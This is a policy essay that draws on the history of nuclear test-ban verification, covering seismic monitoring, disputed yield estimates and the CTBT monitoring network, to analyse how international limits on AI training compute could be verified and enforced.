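Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* covers the test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. Gallagher finds that the dominant assumptions about verification in American policy made stable agreement harder to reach. A treaty needs a coalition of supporters inside each government as well as a bargain between governments, and both depend on a compromise about how much verification is enough. In Gallagher's view, the end of the Cold War did not settle how much is enough.

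Daley uses this history to separate the role of scientists from that of politicians. Scientists can narrow the range of reasonable answers by measuring detection limits, false-alarm rates and the costs of evasion. Politicians choose within that range, and some of them exploit real uncertainty. Opponents of a ban, for example, made the most generous assumptions about how easily a violator could muffle an explosion, and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to refuse. Supporters stressed how hard the necessary digging would be and the consequences of getting caught, but neither side could derive its standard from the physics.

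A 1993 article in *Science & Global Security*, also called *The politics of verification*, is more accusing. It argues that opponents misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and then called them a fatal flaw, when the real obstacle was that several administrations were unwilling to face the question of testing itself. If that is right, better sensors could not have satisfied the opponents. Gallagher's account gives evidence a larger role, and the talks of the early 1960s lend it some support, because Washington reduced its demand for inspections as estimates of the number of doubtful events fell.

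The standard also depends on what each government assumes about the other. Amy Woolf's report for the US Congress, *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), describes two starting points. An analyst can assume that the other side wants to cheat and look for ways it might do so, or assume that both sides want to comply. During the 1970s and 1980s many Americans assumed the worst and imagined elaborate schemes for hiding missiles. In 2002 the United States and Russia agreed to reduce their strategic warheads in the Moscow Treaty, which had no verification provisions. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that neither side had an interest in evading it. Relations with Moscow had improved by then, though American monitoring was still imperfect.

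Panda and McKeon warn AI researchers against planning verification around the worst case, but recognise that governments find worst cases harder to dismiss when the stakes are high. Governments that fear a rival will secretly cross some AI threshold first could move back towards the strict verification standard of the 1970s, or adopt an even stricter one.

### Certainty, adequacy and effectiveness

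The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI called total certainty unobtainable in its study *Verification: How Much Is Enough?*, and Woolf agrees that no treaty is completely verifiable. Critics of arms control have often argued as if certainty were necessary. American officials have instead used the terms "adequate" and "effective", whose meanings overlap.

| Standard | Where it comes from | What monitors must detect |
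|---|---|---|
| Certainty | critics of arms control | every violation |
| Adequate verification | US government, strategic arms talks of the 1970s | militarily significant violations, in time to offset the risk |
| Effective verification | Paul Nitze, talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s | militarily significant violations, in time to deny the violator the benefit |
| Effective verification, extended | James Baker, talks on strategic arms reductions | the same, plus patterns of small violations that pose no immediate risk |

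Reagan administration officials adopted the word "effective" because they thought "adequate" was too weak. They believed the Soviet Union had broken some treaty provisions without gaining any military advantage, and they wanted to detect and answer such violations too. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* interpreted the new word as emphasizing on-site inspection. But Nitze's definition, which Ford (2009) quotes in *FMCT Verification*, is almost the same as the older meaning of "adequate". Woolf also finds that the two standards looked much alike when officials were asking the Senate to approve a treaty.

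In 1988 Nitze told senators that he had high, though not perfect, confidence in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and that the United States would have a real prospect of noticing any militarily meaningful deployment. Two years later East Germany announced that it was eliminating its SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty obliged the Soviet Union to destroy. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2009), the United States had not known that East Germany, Czechoslovakia or Bulgaria had any. None of the three had joined the treaty, so it was unclear whether Moscow had violated it. The episode counts against Nitze's confidence in detection, but it would count against his standard only if the missiles were militarily significant.

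The military significance of a violation depends on what each side already has. Ford considers a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons. If China had 200 to 300 weapons, secretly making material for 30 more would not overturn the strategic balance. In a country with no weapons, material for one or two would matter a great deal. Complete nuclear disarmament is even harder to verify, because the first hidden weapon would be significant. A halt to advanced AI training would be hard to verify for the same reason if one forbidden model could give its owner a large advantage.

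### When cheating is deterred

NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* lists three things that help make an agreement viable: the ability to detect a significant violation, the speed of detection, and the response.

Let *p* be the probability that the other side detects a violation in time to act, *L* the violator's loss if that happens, and *G* the gain the violator expects from cheating. Cheating is a bad bet when

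*p* × *L* > *G*.

If the gain is 12 and the loss is 40, in arbitrary units, *p* must exceed 12/40, or 30 percent. This condition assumes that the violator knows roughly what *p* is, cares only about the average outcome, and always pays the penalty when caught.

The Bethe Panel's point about several tests follows from this. If each test has a 10 percent chance of being caught and a new weapon needs five tests, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41 percent. The expected penalty is then 16.4, more than the gain of 12. If one test were enough, the expected penalty would be only 4, and the cheat would go ahead. Weak sensors can therefore deter a programme that needs many tests. But an AI developer may need to complete only one large training run. Monitors get several chances to notice a run that lasts for months, but the model is nearly finished by the last of them.

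*p* also has to be the probability of detecting the method a violator would choose. If monitors would catch 95 percent of forbidden runs at declared data centres but only 20 percent at secret ones, a well-informed violator would build a secret data centre. In the example, 20 percent is too low to deter the violator, however good the monitoring of declared sites is.

Doubt about the penalty weakens deterrence as much as doubt about detection. Woolf reports that many Americans opposed Cold War treaties because they expected their own government to detect violations and do nothing. If governments respond to only half of the violations they detect, the required *p* in the example rises from 30 to 60 percent. Ifft, in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, calls effective response probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes. Agreeing in advance on how to respond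 to a violation could therefore strengthen deterrence as much as a large improvement in sensors.

Even certain detection does not deter a violation if the gain is larger than any possible penalty. A government might believe that a lasting lead in AI is worth that much. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) argues that monitors should try to prevent violations because a catastrophe could make later penalties pointless. It proposes chips with a secure processor that blocks forbidden computations, such as those that contribute to a training run above an agreed limit. The chip would disable itself if anyone tampered with it, and an agreed group of parties could update its rules.

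Deterring secret cheating does not guarantee restraint either. American intelligence estimated in 1957 that if the Soviet Union badly needed to test and faced a high risk of detection, it would probably renounce a moratorium openly and blame the West. Other governments would at least know that the agreement had ended.

### When detection comes in time

Detection is useful as a defence when

*T*<sub>detect</sub> + *T*<sub>respond</sub> < *T*<sub>pay</sub>,

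where *T*<sub>pay</sub> is the time from the start of cheating until it brings a benefit that others can no longer take away.

A state's breakout time is how long it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. Inspectors can estimate it from the state's uranium stocks and enrichment plants. Suppose it is 90 days, inspectors visit every 30 days, laboratories need 10 days to analyse samples, and governments need 30 days to respond. Detection and response would then take at most 70 days, which is soon enough. If the state then builds enough centrifuges to reduce its breakout time to 14 days, even weekly visits are not enough, because detection and response could still take up to 47 days.

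A test ban usually allows more time for detection, because a country still has to manufacture and deploy the weapon after a successful test. An answer that arrives after several months can therefore still be useful.

For AI, suppose that an advantage becomes irreversible when training ends. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 56 million chip-hours, or 23 days on a cluster of 100,000 chips. The detection and response times below are assumptions.

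| Violation | Time to detect | Time to respond | Time until training ends | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> operations on 100,000 declared chips, monthly audit | up to 30 days | 7 days | 23 days | no |
| Same run, power meter at the site | 1 day | 7 days | 23 days | yes |
| 10<sup>26</sup> operations on 5,300 smuggled chips, found by spies | 12 months | 3 months | about 14 months | no |
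| 10<sup>24</sup> operations on 100,000 declared chips, power meter | 1 day | 7 days | under 6 hours | no |

Even a perfectly accurate audit can come too late. In the case of the smuggled chips, the intelligence was good but the response was too slow. Governments that could act within a month would have stopped that run. If the limit were a hundred times lower, a large cluster could finish a forbidden run before anyone had checked the alarm.

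Late detection is also less useful for AI because model weights are easy to copy. Inspectors who find hidden uranium can weigh it, seal it and take it away, but if they find a trained model and delete it, they can't show that no other copy exists. Developers save checkpoints during training, so a violator could have a useful copy before the run ends, which makes the deadline for detection earlier than the table assumes. Daley writes that detecting a run only after someone has copied the model provides information but not a warning. Other governments could still use that information to prepare defences, or to try to deny the violator the chips needed to run the model widely.

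A government might also ask how far ahead a violator could get before anyone noticed. METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, they doubled about every seven months, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026). If a violator keeps up the faster pace for *t* months while everyone else stands still, its time horizon grows by a factor of 2<sup>*t*/3.6</sup>.

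| Undetected time | Growth at a doubling every 3.6 months | Growth at a doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |

The growth rate is better established than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, which would put the six-month gain between about 2.9 and 3.6 times. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. As of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest.

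Nobody knows how much military advantage a threefold longer time horizon would give. The calculation also probably exaggerates what a hidden project could do, because METR's trend comes from leading companies with far more compute than a secret cluster would have. If the other side continued its own research, the gap would grow more slowly.

The same formula can set a deadline for detecting a violation and responding to it. A government that could tolerate a rival's time horizon growing by half would have 3.6 × log₂ 1.5, or about 2.1 months. At the older pace it would have had 4.1 months, so a schedule based on the trend published in 2025 would now space inspections about twice as far apart as it should. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse doubt that anyone can set a reliable schedule for AI inspections, because there is no mature science of predicting AI progress.

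The pace may change again, so an agreement would need a way to shorten its deadlines without being renegotiated. METR has also studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the study's central finding as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

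### A specification for AI

According to Daley, negotiators of a compute threshold would have to decide the size of undeclared run that monitors must catch, with what probability, and how quickly. They would also have to decide how to add up the compute of a run split between sites, and when better algorithms have made the threshold obsolete. A complete specification would also include a false-alarm rate, the sites covered, who judges the evidence, and what happens after that judgment.

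The false-alarm rate determines how much an alarm proves. Suppose one of 1,000 data centres is cheating, monitors have a 90 percent chance of detecting it, and each innocent site has a one in 1,000 chance of ever causing an alarm. Monitors should expect about 0.9 true alarms and one false one, so an alarm is slightly more likely to be false than true. If there is only a one in ten chance that one of the sites is cheating, about 8 percent of alarms are true. Suppose an independent check then confirms 90 percent of real violations and 5 percent of false alarms. A confirmed alarm would be true about 94 percent of the time in the first example and 62 percent in the second. An alarm based on a single power reading therefore justifies a site visit but not a sanction.

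Woolf describes judging the result as an essentially political process that begins after analysts have done what they can with the data. In the United States, according to The Foreign Service Journal, the secretary of state signs a formal assessment of whether a treaty can be verified, and the intelligence agencies usually prepare their own. The journal advises admitting when effective verification is impossible, since the government can still pursue an agreement that serves its interests.

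Vague rules make this judgement harder. The SALT II treaty of 1979 allowed each superpower to encode the data its missiles transmitted during flight tests, except where this impeded verification. It didn't specify which data verification required. According to SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, Soviet encryption increased, and President Reagan included it in a list of alleged violations in January 1984. An AI agreement that let operators withhold anything "not needed for verification" would invite the same dispute. Daley suggests testing disputed methods of evasion against scenarios the parties agreed in advance, with independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. Where the details are too sensitive to publish, a panel that both sides trust would review them.

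The requirements differ greatly among four kinds of rule. Under a warning arrangement, the parties declare large training runs but may continue them. A cap forbids runs above a certain size, and a halt forbids nearly all training of advanced models. A domestic safety law requires developers to test their models and report the results. The figures in the table are illustrative, but they follow from the two conditions.

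| Requirement | Warning arrangement | Cap on training | Halt | Domestic safety law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest violation to catch | undeclared run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations | run just above a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> | run of 10<sup>24</sup>, and some research | release of an untested model, or a false report |
| Chance of catching it | about 50% | about 90% | above 95% | 5 to 20%, with heavy fines |
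| Time to detect and respond | two to three months | less than 23 days on a large cluster | hours | before release |
| False alarms | several a year | about one a year | about one a year, across many more sites | many, if a request for records can resolve them |
| Coverage | largest data centres | all large data centres, and smuggled chips | nearly all advanced chips, and key researchers | developers under the country's law |
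| Who judges | each government | joint technical body, then governments | joint body able to act at once | regulator, then courts |
| What follows | questions and closer monitoring | end of the run, loss of market access | immediate shutdown | fines, withdrawal of the model |

Present methods come closest to supporting a warning arrangement. Satellites, chip counts and power meters could together give early evidence of many large runs. If monitors miss a run, the other side will be surprised, but it is less likely to be far behind because it has kept developing its own models. However, the meters remain untested on whole data centres and can't show a run's size, and monitors would miss some runs split between undeclared sites. The arrangement could tolerate these gaps if its members didn't treat a lack of warnings as proof that nothing was happening.

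A cap requires reliable evidence that no forbidden run took place. Compute accounting could in principle provide it, but the technology may take five years to develop, according to the Oxford Martin estimate. Governments that allowed extensive physical access could probably enforce a rough cap at declared sites sooner. Intelligence agencies would still have to find smuggled chips, and nobody has measured how likely they are to succeed.

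No present method could verify a halt at the speed listed in the table while large clusters kept running. The parties would have to make forbidden training physically difficult in advance, by separating chips into small groups with slow connections or by installing chips that block it. Switching off the clusters would be easier to verify, since any substantial use of power would be suspicious, but it would stop most legitimate use of AI. Small-scale research on unregistered chips would probably still go undetected.

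A government could enforce parts of a domestic safety law now, because it knows who the main developers are and can demand records under threat of prosecution. If a company would save $10 million by skipping tests and faced a $200 million fine, a 5 percent chance of being caught would cancel the expected gain. Because evaluations can't certify that a model is safe, a regulator could more easily enforce a duty to test models than a duty to make them safe. Quick detection would matter most for models whose weights the developer intends to publish, because no court can recall the weights afterwards.

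Access to evidence would also depend on the law. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but kept the right to remove confidential information from the published version. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside experts could not check METR's judgement without seeing it. A law could give a regulator the unredacted evidence and let it appoint a second team to review the findings.

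## Whether detection made the test bans possible

Building a detection system helps governments agree only if the lack of one is what stops them. People who compare AI rules with test bans usually assume that poor detection was the obstacle to banning nuclear tests. If they are right, states should have banned only the tests they could detect, then widened the ban soon after the instruments improved.

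### A pause without monitors

The 1963 treaty, which banned all but underground tests, is the best evidence for this view. President Eisenhower had already suggested this approach in April 1959, when he proposed banning only "policeable" tests, meaning those in the ocean and in the atmosphere up to 50 km.

However, the treaty's bans do not exactly match what the United States could detect. In 1962 a Pentagon panel under Paul Nitze judged that the United States could detect tests in the atmosphere and under water well enough, but would have difficulty detecting them in outer space. The treaty bans tests in space anyway, and its five articles do not mention verification. The United States did not launch its first satellites designed to detect tests in space until October 1963, after the treaty had been signed and ratified.

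Detection does not explain the timing either. Khrushchev angrily rejected Eisenhower's offer in 1959 and accepted much the same terms four years later. Richards and Zavales recount that the huge test series of 1961 and 1962 raised radioactivity around the world, and that some scientists warned that milk might become unsafe. American strategy was moving away from very large warheads, which reduced the need for tests in the atmosphere. The Cuban missile crisis then made both governments more willing to compromise.

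The tests that monitors could detect were therefore roughly the same ones that spread fallout and that the armed forces could give up. The armed forces wanted to keep testing underground, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff made an extensive programme of underground testing the first of their four conditions for supporting the treaty. Richards and Zavales doubt that Congress would have accepted a comprehensive ban in 1963 even if the negotiators had agreed on a number of inspections. Because so many explanations fit the 1963 treaty, it is impossible to tell from that case alone which mattered most.

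The moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is a clearer case, because it began with no monitoring system. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. It had finished a large series of tests nine days earlier, and Eisenhower dismissed the announcement as a gimmick. But in August he offered to stop for a year from the start of negotiations on 31 October. All three countries tested heavily in the two months before then and paused for almost three years afterward. Eisenhower had made any extension depend partly on progress in installing a control system, but the pause continued even though nobody built one.

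The moratorium ended at the end of August 1961, when the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It had obviously been preparing for some time. The American government had not even let its weapons laboratories buy cable, in case the purchase looked like a plan to break the moratorium. A panel under Hans Bethe later concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research during the pause.

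States can evidently stop testing without being able to check on each other, at least for a while and when each is free to start again. The end of the moratorium also shows a limit of detection. The 170 control posts that the Conference of Experts had recommended would have recorded the first new explosion, which Moscow was not trying to hide, but not the preparations for it.

### What the research money bought

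American seismology was a small field when governments first asked seismologists to monitor a test ban. Before 1960 it received about $0.7 million a year in national funding. In March 1959 the Berkner Panel recommended that the government spend about $18 million a year, roughly 26 times as much. It also recommended an additional $12 million a year for two years for experimental explosions. Congress funded seismology at about the level the panel proposed.

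The panel wanted 100 seismometers at each array station instead of 10, which would make the first motion of a wave easier to read. It also proposed unattended stations 170 km apart in earthquake regions and expected these to identify 98 percent of events the size of a 1-kiloton explosion. Its key recommendation was less ambitious. It wanted 100 to 200 of the world's existing stations fitted with modern instruments as soon as possible.

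Project Vela, which the Defense Department's research agency started in 1959, carried out much of this programme. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey set up the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network under the project, and the network soon had about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States. Until then, seismologists had worked largely from paper records that rarely left the institution that owned them. Every station in the new network recorded continuously in the same format, so researchers could compare signals from the same event recorded in many countries. Most of those signals came from earthquakes, and they helped to establish the theory of plate tectonics.

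The network proved useful almost immediately. On 11 October 1961 six of its stations and one in Sweden recorded the first Soviet underground nuclear test, which had a magnitude of about 4.8. Someone in the West apparently identified it correctly, but most specialists did not list it as the first Soviet underground test until the 1980s. The US government announced a larger Soviet test the following February, and supporters of a ban praised how quickly monitors had identified it. Few if any of them knew about the earlier success, which would have helped their case.

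Vela also paid for seven small arrays in the United States. The first, at Fort Sill in Oklahoma, seemed able to detect events of magnitude 4 from more than 3,200 km away, but to identify explosions reliably only when they approached or exceeded 5 kilotons. Other researchers found that lowering a seismometer into a deep borehole improved the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of five to ten.

The researchers lacked nuclear explosions to study, so Vela's planners wanted to set off small ones. Soviet negotiators feared that these would serve as cover for weapons development, and the Defense Department did plan to study weapons effects at the same time. Because the two sides could not agree on safeguards, the United States postponed the nuclear explosions and went ahead with chemical ones.

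The 1963 treaty accidentally solved this problem by letting underground testing continue. Richards and Zavales conclude that the great improvements in monitoring came from watching those tests rather than from the earlier work for the negotiations. Over many years, seismologists could compare explosions at known test sites with nearby earthquakes until they knew which differences were reliable.

Detection research relied on the kind of tests a ban would stop, which complicates the claim that the research prepared the way for a ban. A comprehensive treaty in 1963 would have cut off most of the data that seismologists later used to show that such a treaty could be verified. They would still have had chemical explosions and the recordings of earlier tests, but they would have learned more slowly and with less confidence.

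The US government also paid for monitoring abroad. In 1968 it agreed with Norway to build a large array in south-east Norway, where the geology is good for recording Soviet tests. The array had 22 groups of seismometers spread over 110 km. PRIO, a Norwegian peace research institute, reports that researchers compared the array's recordings with American and Soviet test records after the Cold War and found that it had recorded every test. That finding is hard to reconcile with the 26 small explosions at Semipalatinsk that Western seismologists found only from regional recordings, unless the array had recorded the signals and nobody recognised them.

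Detection seems not to have been the only obstacle to a comprehensive ban. Monitoring reached the level that Washington had wanted in 1963 by around 1970, but the treaty that followed, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, only limited tests to 150 kilotons.

### The dispute over 150 kilotons

Seismologists anywhere in the world can easily detect and identify a 150-kiloton explosion, so the limit was far above what monitoring required. Accounts differ on how the two governments chose it. According to Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine in *The politics of verification*, the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then learned overnight that the defence secretary insisted on at least 150, and raised the offer before the Soviet side replied.

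William Hyland, a former deputy to Kissinger, remembered the proposed limit coming down instead. In a version printed in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), the American military wanted 600 kilotons and Kissinger settled on 200 with the Soviet foreign minister. Kissinger later decided this was still too high, so Nixon proposed 150 at the summit, and the Soviet leaders went into another room to discuss it.

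Neither account attributes the choice of 150 kilotons to what seismographs could do. Van der Vink and Paine think the limit's main attraction was that it hardly affected American weapons programmes. The treaty also let both countries test above the limit until 1976, and the United States used the time to test new warheads with roughly two to seven times the permitted yield.

Detecting a large explosion is much easier than measuring its yield, though, and the difference in rock between the American and Soviet test sites soon caused problems. The hot upper mantle beneath Nevada absorbs much of the energy of P-waves, so a formula derived there overestimates Soviet yields. American seismologists had seen the effect in 1965, when they applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska and got 300 kilotons.

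The remedy is to subtract a correction from the magnitude of a Soviet test before converting it into a yield. For large explosions in Nevada, Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, use the formula

log₁₀ *Y* = 1.25*m* − 4.95,

where *Y* is the yield in kilotons and *m* is the body-wave magnitude. If *c* is the correction, a Soviet test has a yield of 10^(1.25(*m* − *c*) − 4.95). The largest Soviet tests after 1976 had magnitudes of about 6.2. The table shows how much their estimated yield depends on *c*. The last column takes 0.45 as the true correction and shows how large a test of exactly 150 kilotons would seem with each of the others.

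| Correction | Who used or proposed it | Estimated yield at magnitude 6.2 | Apparent yield of a 150 kt test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | US government until 1977 | about 630 kt | about 550 kt |
| 0.2 | US government from 1977 | about 355 kt | about 310 kt |
| 0.35 | a lower estimate, from the shape of the P-wave signal | about 230 kt | about 200 kt |
| 0.45 | Evernden and Marsh, for Semipalatinsk | about 170 kt | 150 kt |

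With the government's correction, a Soviet test exactly at the limit would have appeared to be twice the limit. Critics of the treaty reported violations of that size. In the 1980s the Reagan administration formally accused the Soviet Union of likely violations.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argues instead that the Carter administration introduced the 1977 correction to make Soviet tests of around 300 kilotons appear legal, because it did not want to confront Moscow. It says that within a year Soviet tests again seemed to be about double the limit. Evernden and Marsh's data do show that the magnitudes of Soviet tests rose after 1976, from about 5.8 to 6.2. With a correction of 0.45, however, that is an increase in yield from about 55 to 170 kilotons, which would bring the tests up to the limit and perhaps slightly over it.

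The case for a correction of 0.45 is strong because two separate methods lead to it. Seismologists estimated Soviet yields from long surface waves, which hot rock in the upper mantle hardly affects, and got figures three to four times lower than the Nevada formula gave from P-waves. P-wave arrival times at a Soviet station in Semipalatinsk, which depend on the same properties of the rock, also implied a correction of about 0.45.

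Even so, the five largest explosions are estimated at 155 to 195 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh attribute this to possible small errors in the formula or differences in the rock. Van der Vink and Paine calculate that all the Soviet tests fall within the scatter expected, at 90 percent confidence, from explosions of 150 kilotons or less. The OTA, a research office of the US Congress, also found in 1988 that the yields were consistent with Soviet compliance. Small breaches remain possible, and the two governments had agreed to excuse one or two slight, unintended ones a year, but the evidence does not fit a programme of tests at twice the limit.

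It is less clear why Washington kept the wrong correction for so long. Evernden and Marsh write that the government never explained its choice of 0.2, although Defense Department studies had shown the effect in the early 1970s. The seismologist Lynn Sykes, who joined the American negotiating team in 1974, recalls in Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts* that two people controlled almost all the information on how to estimate Soviet yields, and that both seemed determined to prevent a comprehensive ban. *Lies that stopped a test ban*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, claims that the accusations were known to be false from the start. The evidence of lying is much weaker than the evidence of error and comes mainly from people on the other side of the argument.

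The treaty required each country to give the other the yields of two past tests from each geologically distinct testing area, which would have let seismologists calculate the correction directly. But the exchange had to wait for ratification, which the Senate twice failed to complete. Some senators objected that nobody could measure Soviet yields well enough, even though ratification would have supplied the data needed to measure them better. The countries exchanged the data in June 1988, twelve years late.

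The Joint Verification Experiment followed that summer, with one nuclear explosion in Nevada in August and another at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. American and Soviet scientists measured both from close by. The United States favoured a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole near the device, the shock wave crushes the cable, and they estimate the yield from how fast it shortens. A statement in the Reagan Library (1988) says that the two experiments had shown the method to be effective and not intrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use.

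The experiment gave seismologists a Soviet explosion whose yield Americans had measured on site, so they could check the correction against it. It also showed that the Soviet Union would let American scientists bring instruments to its main test site, 25 years after the two governments had failed to agree on a handful of inspections. The two governments added detailed verification rules to the treaty, and the Senate approved it unanimously in September 1990.

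The new rules did not settle whether to stop testing. President Bush's administration told the Senate that it would need an unspecified period of experience with them before it could consider further limits. By then the United States had carried out about 220 tests since the limit took effect, and the Soviet Union about 278.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

While the superpowers argued about yields, another group of scientists was designing a monitoring network for a treaty that nobody was yet negotiating. In July 1973, experts from several countries had met in Geneva to discuss seismic monitoring. Two young Swedish researchers who attended, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, became convinced that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete, and they wanted a permanent group with a mandate from governments. According to *The GSE Story* (Console 2025), the disarmament conference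 in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976.

The group's task was to specify an international monitoring system made up of a worldwide set of seismic stations, a way of exchanging their data quickly, and centres to process the data. Governments confined the group to seismology for political reasons. Dahlman (2013), in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, writes that they regarded its work neither as a substitute for negotiations nor as a commitment to begin them. This probably made it easier for governments that opposed a ban to send scientists.

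The experts met for four weeks a year, while hundreds of others built stations and tested equipment in their home countries. The group had only two chairmen in 20 years, and Dahlman was the second. By 1978 it had proposed a network of more than 50 stations. Communications were the main constraint, since a telex line then carried about 80 bits a second. The group therefore divided the data into two levels. Stations would routinely send a few measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and would send the full recording only when someone asked for it.

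Over the next two decades the group ran three large trials, mostly on signals from ordinary earthquakes.

| Trial | Participation | Data sent | Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | mainly brief measurements, over the world's weather-reporting links | centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington |
| 1991 | similar | measurements and full digital recordings, over faster links | the same three and Canberra |
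| 1995 to 2000 | 60 countries, with 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations | continuous recordings from primary stations, others on request | one centre near Washington |

The second trial led the group to simplify its plan. About 50 primary and 100 auxiliary stations would send their data to one processing centre instead of several. The CTBT's network uses the same arrangement.

The third trial was already running while diplomats wrote the treaty. Its centre listed 99,212 events in its reviewed bulletins and trained analysts who later worked on the permanent system. Engineers had moved the centre's software to Vienna by early 2002. The treaty's networks for underwater sound, infrasound and radioactivity were new, but their designers modelled them on the seismic network.

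Nearly everyone who has written about the group's success belonged to it, including Dahlman and Console. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of the Norwegian array by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, reports that the negotiators drew heavily on the group's work, but two of those three were also members. Still, anyone can compare the group's design with the treaty's network, and the resemblance is too close to be a coincidence.

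### Why the treaty came in 1996

The political change that made a treaty possible had little to do with detection. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. The Reagan administration refused, and Soviet tests resumed in February 1987. By then, seismology was well beyond what the US government had asked for in 1963.

Two years later, two Soviet underground tests leaked radioactive material, and a popular movement in Kazakhstan demanded the closure of the Semipalatinsk test site. The last Soviet test took place at Novaya Zemlya in October 1990, and the Kazakh government closed Semipalatinsk the following August. Mikhail Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium in October 1991, which Boris Yeltsin continued for Russia, and France stopped testing in April 1992. That September the US Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium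 over the administration's objections. Congress allowed at most 15 tests after the moratorium, and none after 1996 unless another country tested.

Protest, the collapse of the Soviet Union and a vote in Congress started this sequence, not a new detection instrument. As in 1958, the countries that stopped testing did so before they had a treaty.

Formal negotiations began in Geneva in January 1994. The conference there could adopt a treaty only by consensus, and its talks ended on 9 August 1996 without consensus. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, a federation of doctors who oppose nuclear weapons, describes how supporters took the unusual step of bringing the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. The vote was 158 to 3, with five abstentions.

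Ringdal and colleagues call these years a window of political opportunity. The window was short, since the US Senate rejected the treaty only three years later. The Group of Scientific Experts had taken eight years between its first mandate and its first large trial. At that pace, scientists who started in 1994 would have held their first trial in 2002. Better computers and communications would have saved some time, but the scientists would probably not have had a tested design ready for the diplomats in 1996.

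The governments could sign before the network was finished. They had a plan that scientists from both sides of the Cold War had worked out together, and a working trial of it.

### The treaty in 2026

Thirty years later the monitoring system works, but the treaty is still not in force. The Arms Control Association considers the system more effective than its negotiators expected, although it operates only provisionally. The United States has not ratified the treaty but has built its share of the infrasound stations. On 5 October 2026 the CTBTO certified one at Palmer Station in Antarctica, which was the last that the United States had to provide, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*.

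Nine of the 44 countries that must ratify the CTBT before it can enter into force have not done so, including Egypt, Iran and Israel. CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) announced another ratification in July, but Tonga is not one of the 44, so the treaty is no closer to entering into force. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said in September that progress with the nine had stopped altogether.

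Nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to adopt voluntary checks at their old test sites in the meantime. Some governments dismissed this idea as premature when his association and others proposed it in 2005. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US nuclear weapons agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let one another bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but do not produce a self-sustaining chain reaction.

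Money is another difficulty. *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the European Union is worried because the budget does not rise with inflation and some members are behind on their payments. The political climate has also worsened. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warning that a new test could lead to others and start an arms race. Kimball knew of no active American steps towards an explosive test this year.

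### How much credit detection deserves

States have accepted limits whose breach they could not detect, including the 1958 moratorium and the ban on tests in space. Detection seems to matter more for a comprehensive ban. The great powers have paused underground testing without good monitoring, but they have never signed a comprehensive ban without it. It is reasonable to want better evidence before signing a treaty, because leaving one is slower and more conspicuous than ending a pause, which a government can do as soon as it becomes suspicious.

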